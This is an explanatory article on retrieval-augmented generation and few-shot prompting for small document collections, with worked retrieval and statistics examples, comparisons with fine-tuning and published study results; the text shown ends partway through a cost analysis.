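# Retrieval-augmented generation: using small datasets with foundation models, and the security risks

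## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and how does it use a small set of documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions using a large language model and a set of documents that the model was not trained on. A search program finds the passages most likely to be relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages. Companies and public bodies use RAG to let people ask questions about contracts, manuals, emails and other records in ordinary language. The set can be small, a few hundred documents or fewer, because the model has already learned language from other text.

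Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies information missing from a foundation model's training data. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks. The relevant ones here are large language models, which generate text. Their training data end at a certain date, and *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, describes this limit as a persistent challenge. Private documents pose a harder problem because they were never in the training data. DGE's *Guide de la génération augmentée par récupération (RAG)* (2024), a handbook for firms from the French government's enterprise directorate, explains that a model with only general training has no information about a particular firm, so it cannot by itself help with work that depends on the firm's own records.

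Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine which token is likely to come next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. With in-context learning, the model learns a task or a fact from the prompt while its weights stay the same, so it does not retain what it learned once the prompt is gone.

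RAG relies on in-context learning. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a RAG system as having two memories, one in the model's weights and one in an external body of text that anyone with access can edit.

The example firm, which is invented, has 400 internal documents, including policies, handbooks and contracts. They total about 600,000 tokens, an average of 1,500 per document. That is far too little text to train a large language model from scratch, but plenty to search.

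### From documents to an index

Bodea and colleagues divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. The firm chooses the documents that the system may draw on, called the collection, and software converts them to plain text. According to DGE, a legal assistant typically needs the firm's signed contracts, a personnel assistant needs collective agreements and job descriptions, and a maintenance assistant needs the technical documentation.

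Software then cuts each document into chunks, passages of a few hundred words at most. The example firm uses chunks of 300 tokens, which gives it 2,000 chunks, about five per document. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* that chunk size is a compromise, because a very small chunk may lack the context that would match it to a question, while a very large one buries the relevant sentence in other text. They compared simple cuts (every 256 tokens, every five sentences, or at each paragraph break) with more elaborate methods, some of which use a language model to find where the topic changes. The simple cuts were better for finding the right document in a collection, but the best elaborate method did better at finding a passage inside one long book.

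Some evidence favors the simple splitting methods that follow the structure of the text. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites a comparison of 36 methods in which groups of paragraphs scored about 0.46 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, while chunks with a fixed number of characters scored below 0.25. The paper also warns that such gains are unstable, and that the effect of chunk size can reverse from one embedding model to another. Splitting at paragraph breaks costs nothing extra, so a small firm could sensibly start there.

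Any cut between chunks can separate a sentence from what it refers to. A chunk that begins "The limit is 30 days" is of little use if the heading that named the limit is in the previous chunk. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic proposed a remedy called Contextual Retrieval, in which a language model writes a short note on the context of each chunk and the software attaches the note before indexing. Anthropic reported that this reduced failed retrievals by 49%, or by 67% when combined with reranking, a step described below. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026) measured a much smaller benefit on 7,318 financial documents, roughly 7% fewer failures, but they had indexed each document whole, so there was less missing context to restore.

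Next, a neural network called an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Akarsu and colleagues used 3,072 numbers per document, while OpenAI's file-search tool uses the same embedding model with 256 numbers by default.

The index holds these lists, each with a pointer to the chunk it came from. For the example firm, 2,000 lists of 256 numbers take up about two megabytes, and an ordinary laptop can compare a question with every one of them. A small organisation therefore doesn't need approximate search, which very large collections need to avoid comparing the question with every chunk, and which may miss a few good matches. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a research competition, reports using approximate search on an index of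 more than 921 million chunks.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose an employee of the example firm asks, "How long do I have to claim back a train ticket?" Three of the 2,000 chunks illustrate what happens. Each is 300 tokens long, but only the key sentences appear here.

- Chunk A, from the travel policy: "Staff must submit an expenses claim within 30 days of the journey, on form T-12."
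- Chunk B, from the booking guide: "Book train travel through the travel desk. The desk can exchange a ticket until the day before; a lost ticket costs extra."
- Chunk C, from the computing handbook: "Visitors can use the guest network with the password at reception."

The same embedding model that processed the chunks now computes an embedding for the question. The retriever, the component that ranks chunks by relevance, compares this list with the list for each chunk. A common yardstick is cosine similarity:

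cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q, and ‖d‖ is calculated the same way from d. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

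Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses three, which represent how far a text concerns repayments, travel and computing. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), which has length 1. Chunk A's embedding is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which has length √(0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01) = 1.034. Their dot product is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 1.02, so their similarity is 1.02 / (1 × 1.034) = 0.986.

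| Chunk | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel policy | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.02 | 1.034 | 0.986 |
| B, booking guide | (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.954 | 0.818 |
| C, computing handbook | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.911 | 0.154 |

Chunk A wins, although it mentions neither a train nor a ticket. Keyword search, the older technique, would see things differently. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace back to work of the 1970s and 1980s. The score of a chunk is a sum over those words of the question that occur in it, and each word contributes

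w × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf)

In this expression, tf is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, dl is the length of the chunk, and avdl is the average length of all chunks. The weight w is large for rare words and small for common ones. It is usually the natural logarithm of (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. A word's contribution can never exceed w, however often the word occurs, and the constant k₁ sets how quickly repetition brings it close to that limit. The constant b sets how much the formula lowers the scores of long chunks. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2, and of b between 0.5 and 0.8, work reasonably well in many circumstances, so a firm can start with values in these ranges without tuning them.

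If "claim" occurs in 15 of the firm's chunks, "ticket" in 30 and "train" in 40, their weights are 4.85, 4.17 and 3.88. With k₁ at 1.2 and chunks of average length, a word that occurs once in a chunk adds 1/2.2 of its weight to the chunk's score, and a word that occurs twice adds 2/3.2. Chunk A contains "claim" once and scores 2.21. Chunk B contains "ticket" twice and "train" once and scores 4.37. BM25 ranks chunk B higher because it repeats the question's words, even though chunk A is the one that answers the question.

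BM25 does better on other questions. If someone asks what form T-12 is for, and "T-12" occurs in only three chunks, its weight is 6.35 and BM25 finds them immediately, whereas an embedding may barely distinguish T-12 from T-21. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) likewise write in *The Fusion Tax* that embeddings handle paraphrase and synonyms but can miss rare terms and identifiers, while BM25 remains strong when a query depends on keywords or names.

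Many systems therefore run both an embedding search and a BM25 search, then merge the two ranked lists. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each chunk's rank and ignores its original scores. A chunk gets 1/(60 + its rank) from each list, and the software adds the two amounts. Suppose chunk A ranks first by embedding and twelfth by BM25, while chunk B ranks second by embedding and first by BM25. A receives 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303, and B receives 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325. B scores slightly higher, but both stay near the top of the merged list.

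On average, combining the two rankings improves retrieval. Akarsu and colleagues tested 23,088 questions on financial documents and found the right document among the first five results 64.4% of the time with BM25, 58.7% with embeddings and 69.5% with both combined. But merging also often pushes relevant documents down the ranking, as it did with chunk A. In tests on seven datasets, Chauhan and Agarwal found that even the best merging method ranked relevant documents lower than the better of the two original rankings did on 13 to 48% of queries, depending on the dataset.

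Reranking can then fix some of this. A reranker is a model that processes the question and one candidate chunk together to assess whether the chunk answers the question. It has to run again for every pair, which is too slow for a large collection, whereas the chunks' embeddings are computed before the question arrives. Systems therefore rerank only a shortlist. By reranking 50 candidates per question, Akarsu and colleagues raised their figure from 69.5% to 81.6%. In the example firm, the reranker puts chunk A back in first place because it is the one that states a deadline.

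Some systems also rework the question before they search. In one technique, a language model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for text that resembles it. Results so far are not encouraging. Akarsu and colleagues saw the success rate of embedding search fall from 58.7% to 54.4% because the invented answers contained wrong figures, and *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* found no clear benefit on 15 development topics. A milder form is to reword the question or split a long one into parts, and OpenAI's file-search tool does both automatically.

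The retriever returns the best k chunks, the top-k; in the example firm k is five. Software then assembles the prompt from a fixed instruction, the five chunks with their sources, and the question:

> Answer the question using only the passages below, and name the passage you rely on. If they do not contain the answer, say so.
>
> Passage 1 (Travel policy, section 4): Staff must submit an expenses claim within 30 days of the journey, on form T-12. …
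>
> Passage 2 (Booking guide, section 1): Book train travel through the travel desk. …
>
> Passages 3 to 5: …
>
> Question: How long do I have to claim back a train ticket?

The total is about 1,600 tokens. A good model will reply that the employee has 30 days from the journey and must use form T-12, and will cite passage 1. The software records which document passage 1 came from, so it can turn the citation into a link that lets the employee check the policy. DGE lists this traceability as one of the method's advantages. The model had no access to the other 1,995 chunks, so if the ranking had left out chunk A, the answer would have been missing or wrong.

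Commercial products work the same way with different settings. OpenAI's file-search tool runs keyword and embedding searches, reranks the results and by default puts up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens in the prompt. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so a sentence near the edge of one chunk falls well inside the next. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the two searches can also be weighted separately; a firm whose staff mostly look up part numbers could give keyword search more weight.

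### The original design and its simpler successor

The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They described the system as a single probability model:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), summed over the top-k passages z

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one retrieved passage. On the left, p(y|x) is the probability that the whole system answers x with y. On the right, p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to z for this question, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator, the language model, produces y given x and z. The sign Σ means adding up the product of these two probabilities for each of the top k passages. The result is approximate because it leaves out all other passages.

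Suppose the retriever gives two passages probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator produces "30 days" with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The system's probability for "30 days" is the sum of the generator's probabilities, weighted by the retriever's: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In Lewis and colleagues' model, the retriever's probability for a passage, p(z|x), grows exponentially with the dot product of the passage's embedding and the question's. A second version of the model computes the weighted sum separately for each token, so one answer can combine material from several passages.

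Their collection was Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and their generator had 400 million weights. They trained the retriever and generator together on pairs of questions and answers, without labels marking the right passage, although the retriever had already been trained on such labels. If a passage made the correct answer more likely, training moved the question's embedding closer to the passage's. They kept the passage embeddings fixed because changing them would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index.

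On Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval. Joint training contributed part of the gain. On the development questions, accuracy was 44.0% with joint training and 41.2% when the retriever was left unchanged.

A common design today skips the joint training. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and placed a retrieved passage before the text it was to continue. Across five bodies of text, this improved the model's predictions about as much as making the model two to three times larger. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with a model that a company offers only over the internet. Ram and colleagues used one passage at a time, but question-answering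 systems like the example firm's put several in one prompt.

This simplifies the mathematics, because the model computes one probability, p(y|x, z₁, …, z₅), from the question and all five chunks at once. The chunks no longer have explicit weights, so how much each one counts depends on how the model processes the whole prompt. This matters a good deal for an organisation with little data, because prompting doesn't need the many question-and-answer pairs that joint training requires.

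### Why a few hundred documents are enough

The example firm has no training set and does not need one. Other people have already trained the embedding model, the reranker and the language model on other data, and BM25 needs only word counts. The firm may want some test questions to check whether the system works, but it can begin as soon as it has collected its documents. DGE regards RAG as open to firms of any size and notes that a ready-made product requires no in-house computing expertise.

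A fact can also be retrieved even if it appears only once in the collection. The 30-day deadline may be in a single sentence of one policy, but an answer needs only one good chunk among the top five. By contrast, a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. Keyword search even gives rare words more weight. A word that occurs in one of the firm's 2,000 chunks has a weight of 7.2, compared with 1.1 for a word that occurs in 500 of them.

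Updating the documents also takes little computation. If the firm replaces its travel policy, the software deletes about five chunks and embeds about five new ones, and the language model stays the same. OpenAI's service automatically chunks, embeds and indexes each new file. To test how well answers follow such changes, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They built one index from the Wikipedia of each date and asked the same model who held each office. The model's answers were correct for 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index, and for 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents had updated the answers without any retraining. This also means that a firm that leaves last year's travel policy in its collection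 can expect some replies to give last year's deadline.

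## How much can a model learn from a few examples in its prompt?

In-context learning lets a model use retrieved passages and also learn a task from solved examples. Few-shot prompting means putting a few such examples in every prompt, before the new case.

Suppose the example firm wants to sort customer complaints into five categories. An employee labels ten past complaints, two per category, and removes the customers' names, since text in a prompt can leak. For each new complaint, software then builds a prompt like this:

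> Assign the complaint to one category: Billing, Delivery, Product fault, Staff, Website. Reply with the category only.
>
> Complaint: You charged my card twice. Category: Billing
>
> Complaint: The courier left my lamp in the rain and now it won't switch on. Category: Delivery
>
> (eight more examples)
>
> Complaint: The box was crushed and the kettle inside leaks. Category:

The right category is Delivery, as the lamp example suggests, because this firm's delivery team handles claims against couriers. Product fault would otherwise be a reasonable answer.

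The software can choose the category y with the highest value of the probability

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₀, y₁₀, x)

Here x is the new complaint, x₁ to x₁₀ are the old complaints, and y₁ to y₁₀ are their labels. With the instruction alone, the model might give Product fault a probability of 0.55 and Delivery 0.40. If the examples change these to 0.15 and 0.80, the answer changes from Product fault to Delivery.

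Examples can show a model what the task is, which labels exist, how the firm distinguishes between them, and what form or tone an answer should take. They are a poor way to supply facts. If a customer asks how long a refund takes, the system must retrieve the refund policy, because ten sorted complaints won't contain the answer. One prompt can include both the policy, as the source of facts, and a few past replies, as examples of the right tone.

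### What the examples contribute

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, with one-shot prompts, which add one example, and few-shot prompts, which typically had 10 to 100. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On one of the eight tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

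Two other GPT-3 results illustrate the difference between format and facts. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, a model can't tell that the answer must be exactly one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples made this clear, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. On Natural Questions, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 14.6% to 29.9%, but Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system had reached 44.5% with a far smaller generator trained for the task.

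Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in the examples had to be right. They gave 16 examples to each of six models, including GPT-3, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across up to 26 datasets, scores fell by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores fell more when they replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or the labels with random English words (5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly). The models had apparently learned how to do these tasks in training, and the examples mostly indicated what kind of text to expect and which labels to use.

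Later work limited this finding to weaker models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, so that "positive" became "negative". This is a stricter test than random labels, because reversed labels follow a consistent rule that a model can learn. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% against the original labels, because it usually followed the reversed ones. Small models hardly changed their answers. Models trained to follow instructions also resisted the reversal, though they were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed labels for film reviews matched them only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

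The firm should check its ten labels, since a capable model may copy a mistake. It should also give its categories names that describe them accurately.

### When a clear instruction is enough

Many current models can understand a task from a one-sentence instruction, so examples help less. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five small or older models sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

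| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

One example was enough to show Llama 3.1 8B the required answer format. Two other models did best with no examples. Their scores may have fallen partly because one or two examples cannot cover four categories, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored well below its zero-example result when given eight. Scores can also be misleading because of how a program reads the answers. Dwivedi and Soni's first program gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.256 with five examples, because the model often wrote a full sentence where the program expected only a label.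 A better program raised the score to 0.785.

Examples help most when the labels follow someone's own conventions. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested models on a specialist scheme for scoring the speech of people with a language disorder. Examples raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.620 to 0.817, and that of another small model from 0.385 to 0.782. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports a smaller average gain, from 0.59 to 0.68, when older open models sorted user feedback by type of request. GPT-4o gained nothing from examples on a similar task in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), possibly because the prompt already defined each class clearly.

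Conventions can also be written down. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) attributes many zero-shot errors to a mismatch with a dataset's conventions and reports that written guidelines improved the results. For the example firm, the sentence "Damage in transit counts as Delivery" might replace several examples.

Including worked solutions in the prompt can make a model less accurate on reasoning problems. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), a model specialised in mathematics solved 83.8% of school problems without examples and at most 74.1% with solutions written by people. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions no longer improved strong models' reasoning and mainly helped them give answers in the expected format.

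The firm could start with a careful instruction and then test whether adding examples improves the results. A few examples are usually enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which used models in place of human annotators, tested zero to fifteen examples and in most cases found little change beyond three to five.

### Letting a search choose the examples

If the firm has hundreds of labelled complaints, it can use different examples for each new complaint. RAG's retrieval step can select them by searching the labelled complaints instead of chunks. The software embeds the new complaint, finds the ten nearest labelled ones, and puts them in the prompt with their labels. For the crushed kettle, it would probably find complaints about other parcels damaged on the way, which are the cases where the firm's convention matters.

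Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared this method with random selection in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, giving GPT-3 the same number of examples with each method.

| Task | Examples | Random | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, exact answers | 64 | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 3 | 87.95% | 91.99% |
| Describing a table, overlap with human text (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 |

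When Liu and colleagues skipped GPT-3 and copied the answer of the nearest example, they got only 24.0% on Natural Questions, so the search alone does not explain GPT-3's accuracy with retrieved examples. Some of the gain did come from facts in the examples, which can supply an answer if the collection contains a close match. For a question about which garden had inspired the Mughal Gardens in Delhi, the search found an almost identical question with its answer.

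The advantage grew as Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool of labelled questions from 1,000 to 70,000. With only ten labelled complaints, the firm has too few to choose from and should use them all. Even with more, a search may not help. In the study of aphasic speech, a fixed set of examples did as well as a separate selection for each chunk. On consumer complaints, *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieved examples beat having no examples, but that comparison doesn't show whether a fixed set would have done as well.

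Choosing examples at random is risky because accuracy can depend on which ones are chosen. Across five random sets of examples, GPT-3's accuracy on one sentiment test ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. Order mattered less in Liu and colleagues' test, where scores ranged only from 41.6% to 42.8% when the retrieved examples were rearranged. But Dwivedi and Soni cite an earlier finding that order can change accuracy by up to 30% in some models.

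### From ten examples to a thousand

Longer context windows allow many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues began the systematic study of this method in 2024 and, according to *AdapShot* (2026), found substantial improvements with hundreds of examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured the effect on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model by an average of 36.8 points. Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, resembles the firm's task. On that dataset, choosing examples by BM25 rather than at random raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Bertsch and colleagues think that the model picks out the relevant examples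 from a long prompt. As evidence, they found that accuracy barely changed when they stopped distant examples from influencing one another and let only the new case draw on all of them.

Stronger models gain less from additional examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance levelled off early on the dataset with 151 labels, and part of its improvement came from producing fewer nonexistent labels. The benefit of more examples also depends on the number of classes. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), performance levelled off at 16 to 32 examples on a task with two classes but kept improving on a task with many.

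Adding examples has helped less with tables of data. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, increased the number of examples from 8 to 512. GPT-5 mini improved from 57.8% to 62.5% and o3-mini from 57.0% to 58.8%, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, improved from 59.1% to 77.7%. They had removed the column names, so the language models could make little use of the general knowledge that would help them with complaints in ordinary English. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) also found that most of the gains on tables came from the first 16 examples, and one model got worse between 16 and 64. The type of task may also matter. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that leading models coped with 64,000 tokens of examples if a few similar ones were enough, but that many models got worse at 16,000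 tokens if the task required understanding all the examples.

With only five categories, the firm has little reason to use many more than ten examples, and each one adds to the cost. If the instruction takes 100 tokens, a new complaint 50 and a labelled example 60, a prompt has 150 tokens without examples, 750 with ten and 60,150 with a thousand. For 10,000 complaints a year, the totals are 1.5 million, 7.5 million and about 600 million tokens.

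A system can avoid much of this work by processing a fixed set of examples once and storing the result, but not if it searches for new examples each time. It can also sort several complaints in one prompt. With 50 at a time, a thousand examples use about 1,250 tokens per complaint, but Dong and colleagues warn that large batches lead to more errors, such as interference between items. In a long prompt, the firm should also mix examples from different categories. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points.

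### Testing with few labelled cases

Suppose the firm labels another 50 complaints, keeps them out of the prompt, and finds that the system sorts 45 of them correctly. Its measured accuracy, p, is 90%, and with n = 50 the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/50) = 0.90 ± 0.083

The true accuracy could plausibly lie between 82% and 98%. The formula that gives this range is rough for small samples and for accuracies near 100%. Wilson's formula handles both better and gives 79% to 96%.

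Now suppose the system had sorted 42 of the same complaints correctly without examples. The examples seem to have added six percentage points, but only the complaints where the two results differ are informative. Say the examples corrected five errors and introduced two. If the examples made no difference, each of these seven changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. The test gives the firm almost no reason to think the examples helped.

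Published studies can also have too few test items to detect small gains reliably. Dwivedi and Soni measured gains of 3.6 points for Gemini Flash Lite and 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini, but with 200 articles they could not distinguish either gain from chance. They estimate that a test would need about 700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of four or five points.

A firm with 60 labelled complaints should therefore keep most of them, say 50, for testing. If it tries several prompts and picks the one that scores best on those 50, the score will be partly luck, and the firm will need fresh complaints to check it. Large effects are visible even in a small test. If adding examples to the prompt corrected ten errors and introduced none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 500 tries.

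## Why not train the model on the documents instead?

Retrieved passages and worked examples affect a model only while they are in its prompt. Training on the documents changes the weights, so a trained model could in principle answer questions about the travel policy without looking anything up. The example firm could afford to train at least a small model. But in most comparisons, retrieval has worked better than training for supplying facts, and the main exceptions involved first expanding the documents into at least a hundred times as much text.

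### How further training works

Further training uses the same procedure that produced the model. Software feeds the model a text, checks what probability it gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the preceding tokens. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.02 after "Staff must submit an expenses claim within", that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.1.

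Continued pretraining applies this procedure to running text, such as the firm's policies and handbooks. Supervised fine-tuning applies it to question-answer pairs, and usually counts only the answer tokens. The firm would have to write these pairs itself or have another model write them.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one, and the result is a complete new copy of the model, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It leaves each original matrix of weights, W, as it was and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

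W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. *CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues, 2026) explains that B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. The firm can store the two matrices in a small separate file.

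The product BA is as large as W, but it can combine only 16 patterns of change. This limits what the model can learn, and also preserves some of what it had already learned. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) describes this trade-off.

### Why a few hundred documents are hard to learn from

A model needs to process a fact in many different wordings before it can use it reliably. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at hundreds to thousands. Popular facts appear on the internet in that many forms, but the example firm's 30-day deadline may appear in only one sentence. Repeating that sentence doesn't solve the problem. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained on sparse text tend to memorise its wording and fail when a question is worded differently. The firm's model might learn to complete "Staff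 must submit an expenses claim within" but still be unable to tell an employee how long they have to claim for a train ticket.

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a problem Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the reversal curse. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A model trained on "the travel claim form is T-12" may therefore fail when someone asks what T-12 is for. Retrieval puts the sentence in the prompt, where a model can easily read it in either direction.

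Yang and colleagues tested continued pretraining on a small, unmodified collection of 265 articles and short books. It contained 1.3 million tokens, about twice as much text as the example firm has. Without access to the texts, Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly before the training and fewer afterward. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of text damaged the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms to be useful. The successful examples of continued pretraining they list used at least 14.9 billion tokens, about 25,000 times the size of the firm's collection.

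Teaching a model new facts can also make it less reliable about facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned more of them, it more often gave false answers about things it had previously got right. Almost everything in the firm's documents would be unfamiliar to the model.

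Training on one subject after another causes a related problem, catastrophic forgetting. When Nayudu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on five subjects in turn with no protection against forgetting, its loss on the earlier subjects rose by 43% on average. They also cite a test in which Llama 2 13B solved 28.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before such training and 2% afterwards. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the training data.

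### What direct comparisons found

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) tested models with multiple-choice questions about events after their training data ended. Mistral 7B got 48% right unaided, 50% after training on the relevant text, 59% after training on ten paraphrases too, and 88% with retrieval. Soudani et al. (2024) compared the methods on Wikipedia articles of varying popularity. Fine-tuning helped, but retrieval worked much better, especially on the less popular subjects. A private document is an extreme case, since nobody outside the firm has written about it.

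The closest match to the example firm is a comparison at the carmaker BMW. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) used sections of customer car manuals, about 230,000 tokens in total, and internal tickets about quality defects, about 1.36 million tokens. The tickets are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. The example firm's collection, at 600,000 tokens, is between the two in size.

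| | Car manuals | Quality tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 2,168 | 3,456 |
| Average tokens per chunk | 107 | 393 |
| Share of unusual words | 1% | 16% |
| Question-and-answer pairs for training | 13,936 | 10,704 |
| Test questions | 1,417 | 2,294 |

GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from the chunks, and later judged whether the systems' answers were correct. Sturm and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B. They planned to test each model in four set-ups: alone, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with both. They fine-tuned the Llama models using LoRA with a rank of 64.

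Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the manuals, fine-tuning alone made no statistically detectable difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, though it raised the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to about the level of unaided GPT-4o. Adding fine-tuning to Llama 3.3 70B with retrieval made no detectable difference. Retrieval also removed most of the expensive models' advantage, since the open models could use a retrieved passage about as well.

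Sturm and colleagues then calculated what a correct answer costs once the user's time is included. Suppose a user checks each answer. If it is wrong, the user either runs the system again or gives up and finds the answer by hand. The expected cost is

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

where G is the cost of running the system once, V is the cost of checking an answer, H is the cost of finding the answer by hand, S is the share of answers that are correct, and R is the probability that a user tries again after a wrong one. Sturm and colleagues set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

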